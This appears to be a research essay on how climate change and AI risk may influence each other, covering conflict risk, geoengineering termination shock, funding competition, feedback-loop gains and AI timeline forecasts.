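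The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the last century. Of 16 causes of conflict, they ranked poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as the most influential. They ranked climate near the bottom and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause.

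On average, the experts judged that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of past conflicts. They put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13 per cent with 2 °C of warming and 26 per cent with 4 °C. Individual answers for 4 °C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. All of these estimates assume that societies stay as rich or poor as they are now.

The experts expected the risk of conflict to grow with warming, but their answers do not imply five times as many wars. One member of the panel, Hendrix (2019), summarised the results as a five-fold increase in risk at 4 °C, which is roughly 26 divided by 5. Dividing them does not give the increase in risk, because the 5 per cent is a share of past conflicts, while the 26 per cent is the chance that warming will substantially raise the risk of conflict in general.

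Hulme objects in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study blurs the difference between climate and climate change. Mach and colleagues counted natural variations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, as well as long-term warming. Their figure of 3 to 20 per cent therefore covers conflict risk from both, and the share caused by greenhouse gas emissions must be smaller if natural variation has usually increased the risk.

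*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a 2024 review, finds that most studies still test how short-term changes in temperature and rainfall affect conflict. Their results could overstate the effect of long-term climate change, because a hot year can ruin a harvest before farmers have time to respond, whereas over thirty years they can change crops or leave. The results could also understate it, because a long drought might do damage that no single bad year reveals.

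*Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning* (2022) trained a model to predict where and when conflict occurs worldwide. Stable background conditions contributed over 96 per cent of the model's predictive power, and departures from the normal climate contributed about 2.5 per cent. These shares measure what helped the model predict conflict, not what caused it, but they are consistent with the experts' view that climate has so far been a minor influence.

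HCSS reports that conflicts over water more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, but warming alone can't plausibly explain the increase, because the planet warms by less than 0.06 °C in two years. HCSS also reports that the EU's climate chief, Wopke Hoekstra, expects climate change to multiply the role of scarce resources in conflict, potentially by four, but this is a politician's forecast rather than a research finding.

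How climate leads to conflict is also uncertain. A failed harvest can make joining a militia more attractive to a farmer who has no other income. But Mach and colleagues point out that hungry people may have less time to fight, and shortages sometimes lead rival groups to cooperate. The experts thought it 67 per cent likely that investment in preventing conflict could reduce the climate-related part of the risk, and 57 per cent likely with 4 °C of warming. The options include crop insurance and cash payments after a drought.

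### Relations between major powers

The expert assessment covers only conflict within countries, while most of the danger from AI depends on relations between the countries that lead in it. Neither the United States nor China is poor or weakly governed, so both lack two of the strongest causes of civil war. Climate stress would have to affect them in another way, perhaps through a dispute over food imports or a war that drew both in. Kemp and colleagues raise the possibility of "warm wars", in which great powers use advanced technology to fight over climate damage, the remaining carbon budget or attempts to cool the planet.

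History gives only limited support to the fear that climate stress will turn countries against each other. Aaron Wolf and colleagues examined 1,831 dealings between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999 and classified about two-thirds as cooperative and just over a quarter as hostile. India and Pakistan kept their 1960 treaty on the Indus through several wars. India suspended it in April 2025, after a terrorist attack rather than a drought.

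Disputes about climate might also reduce cooperation on AI, if states have a limited capacity to cooperate. Disputes can spread from one subject to another. In August 2022, China broke off climate talks with the United States because the Speaker of the House had visited Taiwan. In that case, however, a security dispute harmed climate cooperation, rather than a climate dispute harming cooperation on something else. In 2026 the United States agreed to regular talks with China about AI even though it was outside the UN climate process. One agreement is weak evidence, but it shows that the two governments can talk about AI while disagreeing about the climate.

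### From conflict to dangerous AI

If climate change caused a serious conflict, AI could become more dangerous because governments might abandon agreements on testing, give AI more control over weapons, or deploy systems before they are ready.

There is reasonable evidence that war speeds up the military use of AI. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots, so both sides have developed drones that can follow a target on their own. But Russia's invasion was not a response to climate stress, so it supports only the link from war to military AI, not the link from climate stress to war.

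The COVID-19 pandemic led to one such hurried deployment. After the British government cancelled school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades. The algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments, and the government dropped it four days after the results came out. It was a simple statistical model and the harm was far from catastrophic, but officials would not have used it without the crisis. A government with little money and repeated floods to deal with might similarly give an AI system control of emergency services without testing it properly.

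Kemp and colleagues mention research linking exposure to natural disasters with stricter rules and harsher punishments. Societies with such rules might welcome AI surveillance, which would make abuse by governments more likely. The link to AI surveillance is a guess, and it has little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

No published study appears to measure whether climate stress changes how states cooperate on AI, how quickly armies adopt it or how carefully companies test it. Models of AI risk usually treat climate damage as an effect of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, includes climate damage caused by AI's energy use.

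An example with invented numbers shows roughly how strong the links would need to be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious breakdown in relations between the leading AI powers, and that a breakdown would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 10 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5.5 per cent. If climate stress raises the chance of a breakdown from 10 to 11 per cent, the overall chance rises to 5.55 per cent, an increase of about a hundredth. For the increase of a tenth that Ord suggests, climate stress would have to raise the chance of a breakdown to 21 per cent. His higher estimate therefore seems to need either a very large effect on international relations or several other mechanisms working at once.

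### The argument that AI will solve climate change

Climate change could also make AI more dangerous by giving people a reason to develop it faster. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro. He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* also quotes him as saying "we're not going to get there through conservation".

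Schmidt was talking about AI's energy use, but people use similar reasoning to oppose slowing AI for safety. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Current efforts will not stop dangerous warming.
2. More advanced AI would provide solutions that people would otherwise find much later or not at all.
3. Limits on AI would delay those solutions.
4. The benefit of having them sooner outweighs AI's emissions and the added danger from developing it quickly.

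The second premise is part of a wider hope that very advanced AI could solve existential threats, including climate change. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down public arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who made this claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI has listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expects (Elsayed-Ali, 2025).

There is a serious case for betting on AI to cut emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and a very cheap way to make clean fuel or remove carbon from the air could save far more than data centres emit. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of producing a technology that cuts emissions by 10 billion tonnes a year, ten years earlier than people would have managed without it. The expected saving is 10 billion tonnes, almost 29 years of emissions from data centres that emit 350 million tonnes a year. The bet is then worth making on carbon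 alone, although at a 1 per cent chance the expected saving would offset less than three years of those emissions.

By the same calculation, developing AI faster would do little to limit warming. People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, a technology that ended all those emissions overnight would avoid about 0.18 °C of warming if it arrived ten years earlier. Delaying it by two years to test AI systems more carefully would add about 0.04 °C. That could still do real harm, particularly if it pushed an ice sheet past the point of no return, but avoiding it is a small benefit compared with the harm of even a slight increase in the chance of an AI catastrophe. The delay would probably add even less warming than this, because new energy technologies take decades to spread.

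Addressing climate change also probably does not require the most powerful AI. Most of the savings that researchers have measured come from small, specialised systems, which governments could support while limiting more dangerous ones. Requiring data centres to add new clean power would constrain AI's emissions without banning any use of it. Schmidt's choice between betting on AI and constraining it leaves out these options.

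His first premise, that the world is failing because it is badly organised, raises another difficulty. If he is right, the obstacle is political, and a better battery may not remove it. Wind turbines already work, yet the Trump administration has obstructed them. Machen (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, argues that because environmental decisions are political and contested, the use of AI in them should be limited and open to public debate. An AI model's estimate of how much land a wind farm needs, for example, can't settle who should have to live within sight of the turbines.

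Supporters of the bet can answer that cheap technology changes politics. Texas became a leading producer of wind and solar power under governments that had little interest in cutting emissions, because developers could make money from it. If AI made clean power much cheaper, fewer people would need persuading. This is the best reply to the political objection, but it again depends on inventions that AI has not yet produced.

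In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus points out that Schmidt has a financial stake in AI. Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt, which plans to build gas-fired power for data centres in West Texas and add renewables later, according to Fortune (2026). His interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

The argument has probably done little to weaken AI safety so far, because the American government relaxed its rules on AI to beat China, not to help the climate. The argument could matter more in Europe, or under a later American government that wanted both rapid emissions cuts and light regulation of AI.

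### If an AI catastrophe came first

AI risks could also affect climate risks. A catastrophe caused by AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a long failure of power grids, would probably reduce emissions at first, because factories and aircraft would stop. Emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and had nearly recovered a year later. The lasting effect would more likely be harmful, since governments would have less money for clean energy and flood defences. Kemp and colleagues also warn that a hotter climate would make it harder to recover from any other disaster.

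The danger would be much greater if people were cooling the planet artificially at the time. In the most studied method, aircraft would spread tiny particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them while the carbon dioxide stays. If the flights stopped for good, the warming they had masked would appear quickly. Kemp and colleagues call this "termination shock" and consider it the method's largest danger.

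If the particles were offsetting 1 °C of warming and 0.8 °C of it returned within ten years, the planet would warm about three times as fast as the 0.27 °C per decade projected for the coming years. This would happen just when the survivors of an AI catastrophe were least able to cope. Cooling the planet with particles could therefore improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one worse.

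No country runs a solar geoengineering programme today, and one would have to grow large before stopping it could cause severe warming. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the operators would have some months to restart the flights before temperatures rose much, and that other countries could take over if they had spare aircraft. An AI catastrophe would have to disable all of these countries for longer than that. A worldwide collapse might do so, but the ruin of one country's economy probably would not.

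### Competition for attention and money

Ord's idea that climate change takes up effort needed for other dangers is easier to test than the rest of the chain. Psychologists call the general idea a "finite pool of worry". Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found that their concern about climate change had barely fallen even though the COVID-19 pandemic had started in between. Similarly, in experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI did not make participants less worried about its immediate harms. Neither team tested whether worry about the climate reduces worry about AI, but both results suggest that people can worry about two things at once.

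Political leaders can also raise the two subjects together. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named the climate crisis and unchecked AI as the two issues that most need world leaders' attention, according to United Nations University's *Aligning AI and Climate Governance*. Opponents of new data centres can serve both causes, since building fewer would lower emissions and slow the growth of AI.

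Money is more limited than worry, but donors give far more to climate work than to AI safety. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors worldwide gave roughly $9 to 16 billion to cutting emissions in 2023, while estimates for AI safety research that year are closer to $100 million. The AI safety total was about 1 per cent of climate donations, so redirecting that share would have roughly doubled AI safety funding. Climate change could therefore draw much more money away from AI safety than AI safety draws from it, but only if climate donors would otherwise have given to AI safety. Most would probably have chosen conservation, health or poverty instead, though no study appears to have tracked such choices.

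### Four stories about 2045

Researchers who study possible futures have only begun to consider AI and climate change together. The Stockholm Environment Institute warns that AI could soon make the standard scenarios used in climate research obsolete, because they do not yet include it.

*Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change* describes four fictional worlds in 2045, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the software company OwnYourAI.

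| Who governs | Emissions | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful companies, with weak states | High, with over 4 °C of warming by 2100 | Unrestricted acceleration |
| States that cooperate through shared norms | Medium | Restraint |
| States bound by formal rules | Medium | Rapid acceleration |
| A world government | Low, with less than 2 °C | Controlled, intensive use |

In the first world, a company that has taken over parts of the American armed forces sells places in enclosed habitats with a stable climate. Its projects make the weather less stable elsewhere, and rival companies prepare to fight it. In the last world, disasters involving AI and autonomous weapons lead to a UN ban on such weapons in 2035, and an elected world government later uses AI mainly to help remove carbon from the air.

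These stories are useful as a source of possibilities, but they are not evidence that climate stress makes AI more dangerous, because the researchers chose which conditions to combine. The two middle worlds have the same level of emissions but opposite approaches to AI, so even in these stories the two risks need not rise together. In the last world, an early AI disaster frightens governments into cooperating, which also benefits the climate, a sequence that discussions of feedback often leave out.

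## How strong the loop is and how fast it acts

The simplest loop between AI and climate change involves the cooling of data centres. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) mentions this loop without estimating its size, but a rough calculation is possible.

### The loop through cooling

Ten years of data-centre emissions at 350 million tonnes a year, the IEA's projection for 2035, would add about 0.0016 °C of warming. That figure uses the best estimate of warming per tonne from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. The IPCC's likely range, 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, gives 0.0009 to 0.0022 °C. Faster growth would still add little warming. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports a highest case in which data centres cause 1.4 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, or about 560 million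 tonnes a year. Ten years at that rate would add 0.0025 °C.

In the second half of the loop, this warming causes data centres to use more electricity. Suppose cooling and other overheads take 20 per cent of a data centre's electricity and each degree of warming raises them by a tenth, which is only a guess. Total electricity use would then rise by 2 per cent per degree, so 0.0016 °C would raise it by about 0.003 per cent. The loop gain, the share of an initial change that comes back after one trip, is therefore about 0.00003.

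A much stronger response would not change the conclusion. If one degree of warming forced every data centre to switch to dry cooling and use 25 per cent more electricity, the gain would still be only 0.0004. For a gain of 0.1, each degree would have to add more than 60 times the electricity that data centres use.

The effect is larger if we count everything AI does to the economy. In the two futures that Ye and colleagues model, AI adds 0.1 and 0.8 °C of warming by 2100 if climate policy stays weak. The larger figure is about 500 times the warming from a decade of data-centre emissions. If each degree of warming raises data centres' electricity use by 2 per cent, the added warming would raise it by 0.2 or 1.6 per cent. Even the larger feedback is weak, and it would take until the end of the century to develop.

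### The loop through investment

In the model, warming also lowers the return on AI, so the planner invests less in it. With little climate policy and AI that resembles information technology, climate damage lowers the best rate of AI investment by 0.12 percentage points in 2050, to 1.96 per cent of output, and by 0.47 points in 2100, to 3.25 per cent. AI investment is then about 6 per cent lower in 2050, and 13 per cent lower in 2100, than it would be without climate damage.

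Climate policy reverses most of the fall.

| Best AI investment rate in 2100 | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Little climate policy | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Warming kept below 2 °C | 3.7% | 12.7% |

(The paper's text also gives a rate of 3.64 per cent for 2050 under climate policy. That is far above the 2.08 per cent the planner would choose that year with no climate damage at all, so the figure probably belongs to 2100.)

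This loop is balancing because AI adds to emissions, warming lowers the return on AI, and investment falls. Ye and colleagues find a similar loop in the wider economy. When they assume warming does more harm, the economy accumulates less capital and emits less, which limits the warming.

AI causes only part of the warming behind these results. In the information-technology future, it accounts for 0.1 of the 3.5 °C in 2100. Damage in the model grows with the square of warming, so AI's share of the damage that year is about 6 per cent. That share rises to 29 per cent at the later peak, when warming is 6.4 °C with AI and 5.4 °C without it. If investment falls in proportion to damage, the warming from AI lowers investment by 1 to 4 per cent, a loop gain of −0.01 to −0.04.

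The same method gives a much stronger loop in the industrial-revolution future. AI causes 0.8 °C of the 4.2 °C of warming in that future, and the damage from that 0.8 °C is roughly 45 per cent of the difference in damage between the two policies in the table. AI's own warming would then explain about 3.4 of the 7.6 percentage points of lost investment. Without it, the investment rate would be about 8.5 per cent instead of 5.1, which implies a gain of about −0.7. Such a large fall in investment is surprising, because 4.2 °C of warming destroys only about 6 per cent of output in the model, even before adaptation. The result should be given little weight until other models reproduce it.

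The best rate also doesn't predict what companies will do, because the planner considers damage far into the future and a company that replaces its chips every five years has little reason to. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by 75 per cent in 2026, and says that further growth depends partly on whether investors keep expecting good returns. A 75 per cent change in one year matters far more than a 13 per cent fall by 2100.

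The rate also doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. In the model, successful climate policy makes AI more profitable. If more investment made AI more dangerous, such policy would therefore reduce climate risk but slightly increase AI risk.

### The political loop

Political effects could be stronger because they can occur before the planet warms further. In the usual version of the loop, the AI build-out strains energy supplies, the strain weakens climate policy, and the dispute over climate policy harms cooperation between states in general. States then compete harder on AI and build more data centres.

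| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Build-out strains energy supplies | Strong in some regions, such as the grid that serves Virginia |
| Strain weakens climate policy | Mixed: more coal and gas, but also faster permits for clean power |
| Weaker climate policy harms cooperation on AI | Conjecture |
| Less cooperation leads to faster racing | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Racing increases the build-out | Good on direction, since governments give it as a reason |

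The third link could work in two ways. One is through warming itself, which is slow. Suppose the AI race led governments to allow an extra billion tonnes of emissions a year, almost three times what data centres may emit in 2035. After ten years, that would add 0.0045 °C of warming, too little for any government to notice. Even if climate damage leads to conflict, which the research supports only weakly for major powers, this much extra warming would hardly affect the risk.

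The other way is through diplomacy. A government that breaks its climate promises may find that others trust it less on AI, and this could happen within months. The US–China talks on AI and other events of 2026 don't fit this account well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that a White House accord that autumn allowed American AI companies to meet and agree on safety standards. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic's call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. There is no sign that climate divided the two sides, though cooperation on AI might have grown faster if the climate talks had gone better.

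Building data centres also provokes opposition. Eco-Business reports that residents of Johor, Malaysia, protested in February 2026 against the amount of water data centres use. Drought would strengthen such protests. Opposition slows construction, so this branch of the loop is balancing. The evidence for it is better than for the reinforcing branch, because opponents have already blocked or delayed projects.

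Nobody can yet calculate a gain for the political loop. The gain is the product of all five links, so small differences in each make a large difference to the result. If a 1 per cent increase at each step caused a 0.5 per cent increase at the next, the gain would be 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If it caused a 0.1 per cent increase instead, the gain would be 0.00001. Cooperation has no agreed unit of measurement, and even the sign of the second link is uncertain, because an energy shortage can lead a government to build solar farms. An average gain would also miss rare crises, in which a single dispute might affect AI policy far more than years of gradual strain.

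### Delays

Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2014 that carbon dioxide has its greatest warming effect about ten years after people emit it. Most of that warming lasts for centuries, so the effect of continued emissions builds up over decades. Natural variation can temporarily hide human-caused warming, and the IPCC notes that it partly did so between 1998 and 2012.

Policy can change much faster. The American permitting bill became law two weeks after its Senate vote, though the power plants and lines it affects will take several years to build. A political loop could therefore start within a year or two, but any effect on emissions would come later.

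Comparing these delays with the pace of AI progress requires forecasts, which are disputed. The main new evidence that advanced AI will arrive early is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation by the research organisation METR. According to the Indian Express, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

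Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the first of these arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

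Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, give 2047. Both groups' dates assume that the technology arrives before 2100. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than popular trend lines predicted.

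Naam's objection weakens the case for 2027, because METR's estimate of the acceleration relies partly on benchmark scores. But there are also reasons to doubt the late forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The institute's survey also came before METR's report. Arrival within about ten years therefore seems more likely than around 2050, though forecasters who did well over 18 months may still be wrong about the remaining steps.

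### Early and late arrival

The table shows how much warming would occur between the end of 2026 and three possible arrival dates. It assumes that data centres emit 350 million tonnes every year, which is too high for the next few years, and that the planet warms by 0.27 °C per decade.

| Very capable AI arrives at the end of | Warming from data centres | All warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.0003 °C | 0.05 °C |
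| 2035 | 0.0014 °C | 0.24 °C |
| 2050 | 0.004 °C | 0.65 °C |

If very capable AI arrives by 2028, neither physical loop has time to affect its development. Other limits will matter more, such as the shortage of memory chips, which the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Climate change could still affect AI politically, but only through strains that already exist or a disaster in the next two years. The main connection would be AI's effect on climate change, through economic growth and clean energy.

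If advanced AI arrives later, climate change has more time to influence it. The IPCC expects extreme weather to hit several crop-growing regions at once more often at 2 °C of warming and above, which would put more pressure on governments. A collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north would be far worse, since it would dry out Europe and weaken the Asian monsoon. The IPCC has medium confidence that these currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100, so a collapse is a possibility for planners to consider rather than an expected part of the loop.

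By 2050, power grids will probably be cleaner, so each new data centre will add less to warming. Late arrival would weaken the effect of data centres on the climate but strengthen the effect of climate on AI, so the loop gain could rise or fall.

Lifland and colleagues call for a deliberate slowdown, which would move the world part of the way from the early case to the late one. During a five-year delay, the world would warm by about another 0.14 °C, which could affect AI policy.

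### The channels compared

The sizes below are in different units because no common measure covers both emissions and the danger from AI. For applications, the upper figure is a saving of 3 billion tonnes in 2035, which Ye and colleagues assume. It is roughly midway between the estimates by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues.

| Channel | Direction | Size | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
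| Power demand | Worsens climate change | 350 million tonnes a year in 2035 | Emissions at once, warming over decades | Good |
| Shared supplies | Mostly slows clean energy, though contracts can speed it up | No global estimate | 2 to 10 years | Good on shortages, weak on emissions |
| Rivalry between states | Worsens both risks, but can favour clean power | Unknown | Months to years | Good on stated motives, weak on effects |
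| AI applications | Either way | Modelled savings of 1.4 to 3 billion tonnes in 2035, before rebound | Years to decades | Good for single sites, weak worldwide |
| Economic growth | Raises emissions if climate policy is weak | 0.3 to 1.1 billion tonnes in 2035 | Years to decades | Models with disputed assumptions |
| Physical climate damage | Slows the build-out, but adds to cooling | Gain of 0.00003 through cooling over ten years, and −0.01 to −0.04 through investment by 2100 if AI resembles information technology | Hours for outages, decades for the loops | Good on outages, one model on investment |
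| Political strain | Makes AI more dangerous | An increase in AI risk of a hundredth to a tenth, by Ord's guess | Years to decades | No direct test |
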